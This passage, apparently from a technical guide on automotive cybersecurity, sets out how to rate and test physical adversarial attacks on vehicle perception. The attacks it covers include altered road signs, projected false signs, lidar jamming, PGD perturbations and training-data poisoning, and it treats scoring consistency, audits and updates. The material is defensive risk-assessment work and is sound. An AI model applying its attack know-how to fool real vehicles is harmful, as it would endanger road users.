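| Success rate per pass | 5% | 90% |
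| Expected successes | 300 | 7 |

The sticker is far less reliable but succeeds about 40 times as often. There are three places where an analyst could record this difference.

The impact rating doesn't always reflect how many vehicles an attack affects. Hamon and Junklewitz write that a successful attack on a whole fleet would raise the potential impact by orders of magnitude. But the highest rating is severe, and one fatal crash already reaches it, so 300 crashes would get the same rating. The number of vehicles can still change the impact if it creates a different kind of damage. One driverless taxi that stops for a false obstacle is a nuisance, but a hundred that stop at once could block ambulances. The analyst should describe that as a separate damage scenario with its own impact rating.

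The window of opportunity is a worse factor to adjust for how long an attack lasts. A sign on a quiet road already scores 0 or 1, so almost no points remain to subtract for an attack that lasts a month. The adjustment would also conflate how easily the attacker reaches the sign with how long the sticker stays there, in a factor that analysts already interpret in two opposite ways.

A separate field for expected successes is the best option, because it combines reliability, traffic and persistence without changing the standard's points. Breier and Hou also keep scale separate. They use it to help decide how much evidence a rating needs, and they warn against counting it again in the impact.

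When an effect stays within one vehicle, they accept documents instead of test results even for severe impact, because they assume the attacker must have had physical access to that vehicle. That assumption doesn't hold for road signs, since someone who alters a sign can harm hundreds of cars without touching any of them. An unattended roadside attack with severe impact should therefore always require test results.

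The 300 is an upper limit, because police would probably inspect the sign after the first serious crash and end the attack. A low number shouldn't improve the rating when the impact is severe, since one success can kill someone. The field is more useful for deciding which attacks to test first and how many runs each one needs.

### Whether anyone notices

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack* found that the standard's example risk matrix gave the same risk value, 5, to a stealthy attack that no monitor flagged in more than 2.4% of samples and to four attacks that the best monitor flagged in 66–100%. The study proposes a correction:

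R = 1 + I × F × E

R is the risk value, I and F are the numerical values for impact and attack feasibility, and E is the evasion factor, the share of samples during the attack that the best monitor fails to flag. E is the study's addition to one of the standard's example formulas. In the study's results, severe impact and high feasibility each count as 2.

| Attack | E | R without E | R with E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
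| Small error based on recorded traffic | 0.98 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Frozen value | 0.34 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Blocked signal | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The last row shows a serious weakness. A monitor detects the blocked signal immediately, so the risk value falls to 1, the level at which a manufacturer may skip much of the testing. But the simulated car still left its lane for about a second. An alarm reduces the risk only if the car or driver responds in time, and E doesn't measure the response.

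E also counts samples rather than attacks. A monitor that flags two-thirds of the samples has almost certainly detected the attack, yet the formula counts a third of the attack as undetected. E does not depend on whether the first alarm comes before the car leaves the lane or several seconds after.

For a perception test, a better measure is the share of runs in which the car detects the attack early enough to prevent the damage. The pass criterion already includes this if it depends on what the car does. In the lidar example, the improved car detected the jamming and stopped in time, which changed the damage scenario and lowered the impact. Multiplying by E as well would credit the manufacturer twice for the same control. E is still useful for comparing monitors or for choosing which of several attacks with a risk value of 5 to address first.

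Earlier methods account for detection and response in different ways. *SARA Security Automotive Risk Analysis Method* has a separate metric for observation by the driving system. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other methods. One, TARA+, includes the driver's ability to control the situation in the impact rating, which makes sense only if there is a driver who can take over. Another adds separate factors for AI robustness and mitigation. Benyahya and colleagues think this addresses threats to perception but complicates the risk calculation.

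#### What passers-by see

None of these measures covers the chance that a pedestrian will notice a strange sticker and report it. Many researchers deal with this by requiring the attack to be invisible to people, but that is usually too strict. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. A less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't make one can still use a more obvious one.

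The perception attack budget can already account for how noticeable an attack is through the time before removal. An odd pattern on a stop sign might last two days on a busy street, while one that looks like dirt might last months. Testers could drive volunteers past the altered sign, ask afterwards whether they noticed anything wrong, and shorten the removal time if most did. The estimate would be rough, but probably better than a guess by the pattern's designer, who knows exactly where to look.

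The expert's 5 cm patch may also be worth the effort reflected in its 22 points because, although it's weaker than a sheet of paper on any single pass, it could stay in place long enough to affect more cars.

### When a simpler attack is enough

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* points out that this takes no knowledge of machine learning, always works, and doesn't depend on light or viewing angle. Wind also knocks signs over, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so a driverless car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A detector that resists tiny changes but recognises ordinary signs less well would be a doubtful improvement.

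The argument is strong for attacks that hide a sign, but it doesn't apply to every sign attack. The answers below for some common cases are proposals based on the path dominance rule.

| Sophisticated attack | Simpler alternative | Difference in the result | Still worth testing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch hides a stop sign | Remove or cover the sign | Little for a driverless car | Only if the patch would last much longer |
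| Pattern changes 30 to 80 | Cover the sign | The car keeps its previous limit and doesn't adopt 80 | Yes |
| Spoofed obstacle makes a car brake | Put a cardboard box on the road | The box affects all traffic, while the false obstacle can single out one car and then vanish | Yes, if someone might target one car |
| Pattern fools only one manufacturer's cars | Remove the sign | Removal affects everyone, so it doesn't single out that manufacturer | Yes, if harm to the manufacturer is a damage scenario |

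The first row shows a gap in the dominance rule, which compares the five factors and the damage scenarios but not how long an attack lasts. Under the rule, a bag that someone removes after an hour makes a patch irrelevant even if the patch would stay up for a month. For unattended attacks, the rule should also require the simpler alternative to reach at least as many vehicles.

It also helps to ask whether a fix for the simple attack would stop the sophisticated one. Suppose a car relies on a map whenever it detects no stop sign. The map helps when the sign is missing or when a patch keeps the car from detecting it. It doesn't help if a pattern makes the car misread the stop sign as a speed limit sign and the car gives detected signs priority over the map. That attack needs its own test, even after the manufacturer has dealt with missing signs.

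Breier and Hou want analysts to record why they excluded an attack and which assumption would reopen the question if it stopped holding. For the hidden stop sign, that assumption could be "the map contains every stop sign on the permitted routes". The manufacturer has to consider the patch again if it later allows the car onto other roads.

### Adding up the factors

Because the points are added, easy factors can offset a hard one. Suppose an attack on a quiet road requires information that only a few people inside the company know, but is otherwise trivial. It scores 11 for knowledge and 1 for window of opportunity, and the total of 12 gives it a high feasibility rating, although in practice it may be impossible for almost everyone. Another attack takes up to a month and requires a proficient attacker, restricted information, moderate access and specialized equipment. None of these requirements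 is hard to meet, but the total is 18, so its feasibility is only medium.

Adding factor scores makes more sense when the factors can replace each other. An attacker can often save time by hiring an expert or buying better equipment, so it's reasonable to combine time, expertise and equipment into one measure of effort. Knowledge and access can be strict requirements. Extra skill may help an attacker do without secret information, but if it doesn't, more time won't make up for the missing information.

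Schröder and Breier's Risk Measurement Framework keeps steps, time and computing resources separate because they concluded that no single value could represent an attacker's effort in machine learning. Their experiment was on data poisoning, so it did not measure physical attacks.

They didn't combine the three measures into one score because, without comparable data from other attacks, they had no common scale. They did add up the steps, because those were all counts of the same kind. A single effort score may still be possible, since they expected comparisons to become possible once researchers had measured more attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the problem of units by assigning points to every level, but that means somebody decided that difficult access should get as many points as an expert with specialized equipment.

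Even their combined damage score needs checking. They describe it as the sum of accuracy and three similar measures, each subtracted from 1 so that a higher score means more damage. The values they print add up to 3.89, but they report 4.62, which is above the maximum possible score of 4.

#### The sum or the profile

The alternative is to keep the attacker profile as five separate levels instead of adding them up. This shows the locked door in the first example immediately and gives testers the limits they need. But profiles alone often can't rank two attacks. In 82% of all possible pairs among the 1,280 profiles, each profile is harder than the other on at least one factor, so an analyst has to decide which difference matters more.

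| Task | Sum | Five-part profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the risk value in the matrix | Works directly | Needs another rule to produce a rating |
| Ranking two attacks | Always gives an order or a tie | Gives an order for 18% of pairs |
| Setting test limits | Leaves too many possibilities | Gives one level for each factor |
| Spotting a single very hard requirement | Hides it | Shows it |
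| Changing to another points table | Changes the total | Stays the same if the levels have the same definitions |

In a TARA, the analyst can use the sum of the factor scores for the official rating and also pass the profile of individual scores to the test team. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* takes a similar approach to the two phases of an attack. Evaluators keep identification and exploitation separate to understand and document the attack, then add the points from both for the final score. If any factor is at its highest level, the analyst should also check whether the sum makes the attack look easier than it is.

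The test record then needs a few more entries for what the factors leave out. For the two worked examples, before the manufacturer adds any controls, it might look like this:

| Entry | Altered speed-limit sign | Laser against lidar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profile (time, expertise, knowledge, window, equipment) | 4, 6, 0, 1, 0 | 4, 6, 0, 4, 4 |
| Sum and attack feasibility rating | 11, high | 18, medium |
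| Effect | Car adopts 80 km/h | Car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Success rate | 5 of 20 passes | 7 of 20 passes |
| Vehicles reached | Every susceptible car for up to 30 days | One at a time while the attacker is there |
| Response by the car | None | None |
| Noticed by passers-by | Test with volunteers | Depends on how well the attacker hides the equipment |
| Simpler attack with the same result | Printed 80 pasted over the sign | Possibly a mirror |

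The sign attack has the lower success rate, but it needs attention first because it is easier to carry out, it keeps working after the attacker has left, and anyone with a printer can use the simpler version.

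## Keeping the limits consistent between assessors and up to date

Two competent teams can agree on an attack's rating and still write very different tests. Suppose both assess a roadside projector that shows passing cars a false stop sign. Team A assumes an expert develops the attack and uses it on an ordinary street. Team B assumes the attacker follows a published procedure at a junction with security cameras. Both teams take their limits from the level tables proposed in earlier sections.

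| Factor | Team A | Team B | Test limit, team A | Test limit, team B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Month (4) | Week (1) | 10 design rounds | 2 design rounds |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) | May write a new attack | Existing code only |
| Knowledge | Public (0) | Public (0) | Donor unit | Donor unit |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate (4) | Difficult (10) | 3 seconds per pass | 1 second per pass |
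| Equipment | Specialized (4) | Specialized (4) | Projector up to €5,000 | Projector up to €5,000 |
| Total and rating | 18, medium | 18, medium | | |

A false stop sign probably has to stay in view for about 2.5 seconds to stop a car. Team A's attacker has enough time, but team B's doesn't, so the car will pass team B's test however weak its perception is. A reviewer who compares only the totals won't notice the disagreement.

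In other cases the rating changes too. The 1,280 attacker profiles form 4,864 pairs that differ by one level in one factor, and in 1,371 of these pairs (28%) the two profiles have different ratings. Some disagreements matter much more than others:

| Disagreement between two analysts | Share of cases in which the rating changes |
| --- | --- |
| Unlimited or easy access | 11% |
| Moderate or difficult access | 44% |
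| Up to one month or up to six months | 63% |

These figures count every combination of the other factors equally, so they don't predict how often real analysts will disagree, but they show where an extra hour of discussion would help most.

### What suppliers and assessors report

The problem appeared soon after companies began using the standard. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) describe their first months of applying it at a tier 1 supplier, which sells directly to vehicle manufacturers. The limitations they discuss include the difficulty of rating attack feasibility realistically and consistently, and technical communication with customers.

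Breier and Hou criticise the attack-potential approach because its results are inconsistent and often don't reflect reality, and because analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. This is probably partly because that factor can be read in two opposite ways, as scarcity of access or as need for access. *WOLVES* tries to replace analysts' judgement with simulation, while Greiner and colleagues propose modified scales, more specific interpretations of the standard and additional examples for its annex.

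More specific interpretations should help analysts within one company rate attacks consistently. But they can make ratings less consistent between companies if a supplier uses its own scale and the customer uses the annex. A supplier should therefore send the five levels and the definitions it used along with the rating.

At the DVCon Europe conference in 2025, Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess other companies' security analyses, said they expect different experts to choose different levels and argued that a numerical scoring system can't remove this uncertainty. Their comparison of HEAVENS with the attack-potential approach started both methods from the same four levels, so it tested the formulas and didn't measure how much experts differ.

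#### An index of expert objectivity

TARA 2.0, the method that Benyahya and colleagues propose for highly automated vehicles, tries to make expert judgement visible. They found that six of the seven steps in an ordinary TARA depend on expert opinion. Their method adds an objectivity index, the mean of four scores between 0 and 1:

O = (c + r + m + p) ÷ 4

Here c is the experts' certainty, r reflects peer review by more than one group, m reflects the use of measurable tools, and p reflects the experts' impartiality. In the example, r is 1 because several experts took part, and p is 0.5 because the experts included vehicle manufacturers, whose affiliation might influence their opinions.

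The index is reported beside the feasibility score but doesn't correct it. The experts also assign the four scores themselves, so a confident team can raise its own index. A peer-review score of 1 doesn't show that the reviewers agreed. Teams A and B could both report an index of 0.9 while one allows three seconds of projection and the other allows one second.

Benyahya and colleagues prioritize attacks with a high index. That makes sense for an auditor who wants to begin with well-supported findings. It may be the wrong order for a perception test, because a new, poorly understood lidar attack would get a low certainty score, and that uncertainty is a good reason to test it.

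#### Measuring agreement

Breier and Hou say they have not measured whether analysts who use their method agree, and they leave a study with independent teams to future work. In the meantime, a manufacturer can ask two analysts to rate the same 20 attacks separately and count the matches.

The raw count can mislead, because analysts who rate most attacks as high will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

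κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the analysts agree on 14 of the 20 attacks, or 70%. Each rates 10 attacks as high, 5 as medium, 3 as low and 2 as very low. By chance, they would agree on 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 34.5% of the attacks. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345) = 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

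Twenty attacks give only a rough estimate. The company should also calculate agreement for each factor, since the projector example shows that assessors can reach the same rating from different factor levels. If agreement is good on equipment and poor on the window of opportunity, the definition of the window needs revising.

### A scoring procedure

The procedure proposed below takes two analysts. Preferably, one comes from another project, because colleagues who have worked together for years may make the same mistakes.

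1. Both analysts receive the same written attack path, including the site, the software version and the points table. The path states whether it describes a first attacker or a follower.
2. Each analyst chooses five levels without seeing the other's choices. For every level, they write down a reason and a source, such as a published experiment, a price list or a count of passers-by.
3. They compare the levels factor by factor before adding any points.
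4. They settle each difference by checking a fact, clarifying the path or looking up a similar attack in a shared library.
5. If a difference remains, the testers cover both levels. Until the results are in, the TARA uses the level that gives the higher feasibility rating.

The reasons are often more useful than the scores. Team A wrote "one month" because it pictured someone inventing the attack, and team B wrote "one week" because it pictured someone copying it. Both estimates may be right, so each needs its own attack path. The teams also chose different streets. If the attacker can pick the location, both paths should use the ordinary street because it gives wider access.

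| Path after the comparison | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total and rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attacker | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18, medium |
| Follower | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12, high |

Both teams initially agreed on a rating of medium, which was wrong for this threat scenario. The rating is now high because the easier attack path sets it.

#### Testing both disputed levels

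Suppose the analysts still disagree about whether someone on that street can keep the beam on a car's camera for three seconds or only one. The testers should begin with three. If the car passes, they can skip the one-second test, because less exposure won't help this attacker. If the car fails, they repeat the test with one second. If it then passes, the result depends on which estimate is right, and somebody has to go to the street and measure how long an attacker could track a moving car.

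Splitting the difference would be a mistake. The midpoint, two seconds, is still shorter than the 2.5 seconds the attack probably needs, so it would produce the same result as team B's limit.

If assessors disagree about elapsed time, one run is enough to settle it, provided the team works for the longer of the two periods and logs the date the attack first works. Success on day 5 supports "at most one week", and on day 20 "at most one month". Disagreements about expertise usually require two teams, because an expert who has already designed a pattern can't forget it and start again with existing code.

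The analysts should settle the disputed levels in writing before the first test run, because once the car has failed, everyone involved in its development has a reason to rate the attack as harder than they first thought.

### A library of reference attacks

Agreed scores are worth keeping, because the next team will face many of the same questions. A library could start with a few attacks from the earlier examples:

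| Reference attack | Profile (time, expertise, knowledge, window, equipment) | Total and rating | Question it settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed 80 pasted over a 30 sign | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, high | Does a quiet public road count as easy access? |
| Pattern on a 30 sign, first attacker | 4, 6, 0, 1, 0 | 11, high | Does writing an attack for one car take an expert? |
| Same pattern, follower | 0, 3, 0, 1, 0 | 4, high | What does a published pattern save? |
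| Laser hides a pedestrian, first attacker | 4, 6, 0, 4, 7 | 21, low | Is a self-built device bespoke if the parts are on sale? |

A library helps keep ratings consistent between teams. For the laser, the worked example used 4 points for equipment instead of 7. If every team makes this choice separately, only some cars will face the laser test.

Breier and Hou provide something similar for four hardware attacks. In one, the attacker recovers a key by measuring a chip's power consumption during encryption. For an unprotected chip, they give a follower with a donor unit 1 point for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 8. They derived these levels from published attacks and warn that other analysts may choose different ones.

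Fixed scores can also lead assessors to agree on a wrong rating. Breier and Hou describe how ThreatSurf, a tool that builds attack paths from reusable blocks, always rates extracting firmware by a hardware attack as needing bespoke equipment and difficult access. Two analysts who use it will both enter a very low feasibility rating, even if the unit has no protection. Each library entry should therefore list the assumed defences, site and software, and the date of its next review.

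New analysts can practise on the library by scoring its entries before they see the agreed levels. The company should keep some entries back for this, because analysts who have memorised the agreed levels will appear to agree perfectly.

### The BSI and ZF audit requirements

Auditors of AI in vehicles also need comparable results. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, an abbreviation it shares with the UK standards body) worked with the automotive supplier ZF on *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), a project to develop generic requirements, test methods and tools for assessing the risks of AI-based systems in vehicles.

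The project produced 50 requirements. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues explain in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* that these cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to its AI components. Slides by BSI (2023) show that the requirements for whole systems draw partly on test methods from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. These methods include stress tests, fault injection and "error guessing", in which testers use their experience to predict where a system will fail.

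Auditors select requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the ISO 26262 scale from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. An ASIL depends on how often a hazard can arise, how well someone can control it and how badly it can injure people, but not on an attacker's effort. Two systems with the same ASIL may therefore need to withstand very different attackers.

#### The traffic-sign trial

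Alagarswamy and colleagues tested whether the requirements worked in practice by applying three of them to a neural network trained on a public set of pictures to classify 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They compared ten possible uses of AI in vehicles and chose a system that only displays signs to the driver, because it was simple to test.

| Requirement | What they did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
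| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Added simulated heavy rain to 2,580 pictures and required more than 90% accuracy | About 79%; failed |
| Same requirement, with an attack as the worst case | Altered the pictures digitally to mislead the network | About 21%; failed |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Checked the documentation, code and data | Passed |
| The model's decisions can be explained | Mapped which parts of 60 pictures per class influenced the decision | Passed |

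None of these requirements limits the attacker. The first requires compliance with an "allowed worst-case error", and the auditor must choose and justify the error, the performance measure and the threshold. The 90% threshold was only an example, and at 75% the same network would have passed in the rain.

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes a picture in small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a set budget. Alagarswamy and colleagues give the budget as 0.3 without stating how to measure it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget applies to each value separately, the attacker may change every value by up to 30% of its range. If the budget applies to the combined change across a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by only about 0.5% of its range.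 Two auditors could therefore both run "PGD with a budget of 0.3" but allow very different amounts of change.

Neither version corresponds to a sticker's size or to minutes spent at the roadside. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test against.

The requirement would fit well with a perception attack budget. An auditor could define the worst case as "an expert with one month, public knowledge, easy access and professional vinyl", add the physical limits for that profile, and require the car to adopt the correct speed limit in every run. Another auditor could then repeat the test.

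The requirement for independent data is useful for the library too. If the manufacturer trains its network on the reference patterns, a later test with the same patterns mostly measures memorization, so testers need new patterns that the developers haven't seen.

A second project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to turn this work into concrete test criteria and recommendations, according to the trade news site B2B Cyber Security. The project doesn't appear to have published results yet.

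### When to reopen a rating

Even a rating that everyone accepts goes out of date. ISO/SAE 21434 treats vulnerability analysis as a continuing task, and Röttgermann and colleagues note that this analysis uses the same methods as the TARA. The software company itemis explains that if a new entry for an installed component appears in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the manufacturer has to assess whether it changes an earlier risk decision, for instance because an attack path has become easier.

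A paper about a new sticker or laser attack on perception usually doesn't lead to a CVE entry, so besides monitoring CVEs, someone has to follow research conferences, code repositories and the shops that sell projectors and lasers.

Breier and Hou name three kinds of event that should reopen a decision about a hardware attack. The first is a change in the vehicle's architecture or in the attackers the manufacturer considers. The second is a new entry in the manufacturer's list of secret keys or of security decisions, such as whether to accept an update. The third is a published attack on the same family of components. The proposed list below adapts these events to perception and adds several more.

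| Event | Factors to check | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone publishes a working procedure | Time and expertise | The projector attack gains a follower path: 18 becomes 12, medium becomes high |
| Someone releases the code | Expertise, perhaps time | An expert's projector attack needs only a proficient attacker: 18 becomes 15, still medium |
| A device goes on open sale, or its price falls | Equipment | The self-built laser becomes specialized: 21 becomes 18, low becomes medium |
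| Secret design data leaks | Knowledge | Up to 11 points disappear |
| The manufacturer allows the car onto other roads | Window of opportunity | Difficult becomes easy: 9 points disappear |
| The manufacturer updates the perception model | All factors, and every test result | Old patterns may fail and new ones may work |
| AI tools improve | Time and expertise | Preparation drops below one month: 13 points disappear |

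Testers should receive the new levels even if the rating stays the same, as in the second row. More people can carry out an attack that now needs only a proficient attacker, so the test should include a team that uses the released code.

#### Model updates

Perception software changes more often than most vehicle components. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) contrasts the static systems of traditional embedded security with AI systems that learn and evolve. After an update, the simplest check is to repeat the strongest attacks from the last test. If one still works, the team knows within a day or two that the updated software is still vulnerable to it.

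If the old patterns all fail on the new model, the team has learned much less, because those patterns were designed for the old model and a real attacker would adapt them. The testers should therefore get a few design rounds with the new model before the manufacturer carries over the previous rating. They also need to know which versions are still on the road, because some owners delay updates and the old patterns still work on cars that haven't been updated.

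An update can also add an attack path. BSI warns that poisoning attacks, which manipulate the training data, are more likely when developers use data or pre-trained models from outside sources. A manufacturer that changes its data supplier should add poisoning to the TARA as an attack path, even if the camera and the road signs stay the same.

UN Regulation No. 156 already requires a management system for software updates. Benyahya and colleagues say its aim is to show that an update doesn't introduce further cyber risk. They also note that manufacturers must renew their cybersecurity and update management certificates every three years. Each renewal is a convenient time for a full review, but three years is far too long to wait after someone publishes a working attack.

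#### AI tools and long estimates

Better AI tools affect many attacks at once, so the manufacturer needs to find the ratings most at risk quickly. The best place to look is the attack paths with 17 or 19 points for time, because saving time can change those ratings most.

A long estimate of elapsed time could be far off. Suppose experts review a digital-signature scheme for two years without finding a weakness, and then a researcher working with an AI model finds one in three days. An analyst who based the elapsed-time rating on the two years would have given the attack 19 points, when three days scores only 1.

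Such an attack would involve no printing, weather or moving cars, so the case can't be used to predict sticker attacks, which will still need days of outdoor trials. But if an analyst gave an attack 17 points because the design work is difficult, that estimate needs new evidence, preferably from a trial with a current coding agent.

#### Keeping versions of the limits

The standard won't keep pace with these changes. If the second edition takes at least three years from a start in 2026, as Krzeszewski expected, it won't appear before 2029. PAS 8475 may be published sooner, but it concerns target ratings.

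Manufacturers will therefore have to maintain their own level tables and give each version a number and a date. Every test report should name the version used. Before changing a limit, the manufacturer should rescore the reference library with the new table. If an entry moves to another rating, someone has to decide whether attacking has become easier or harder or only the definition has changed.
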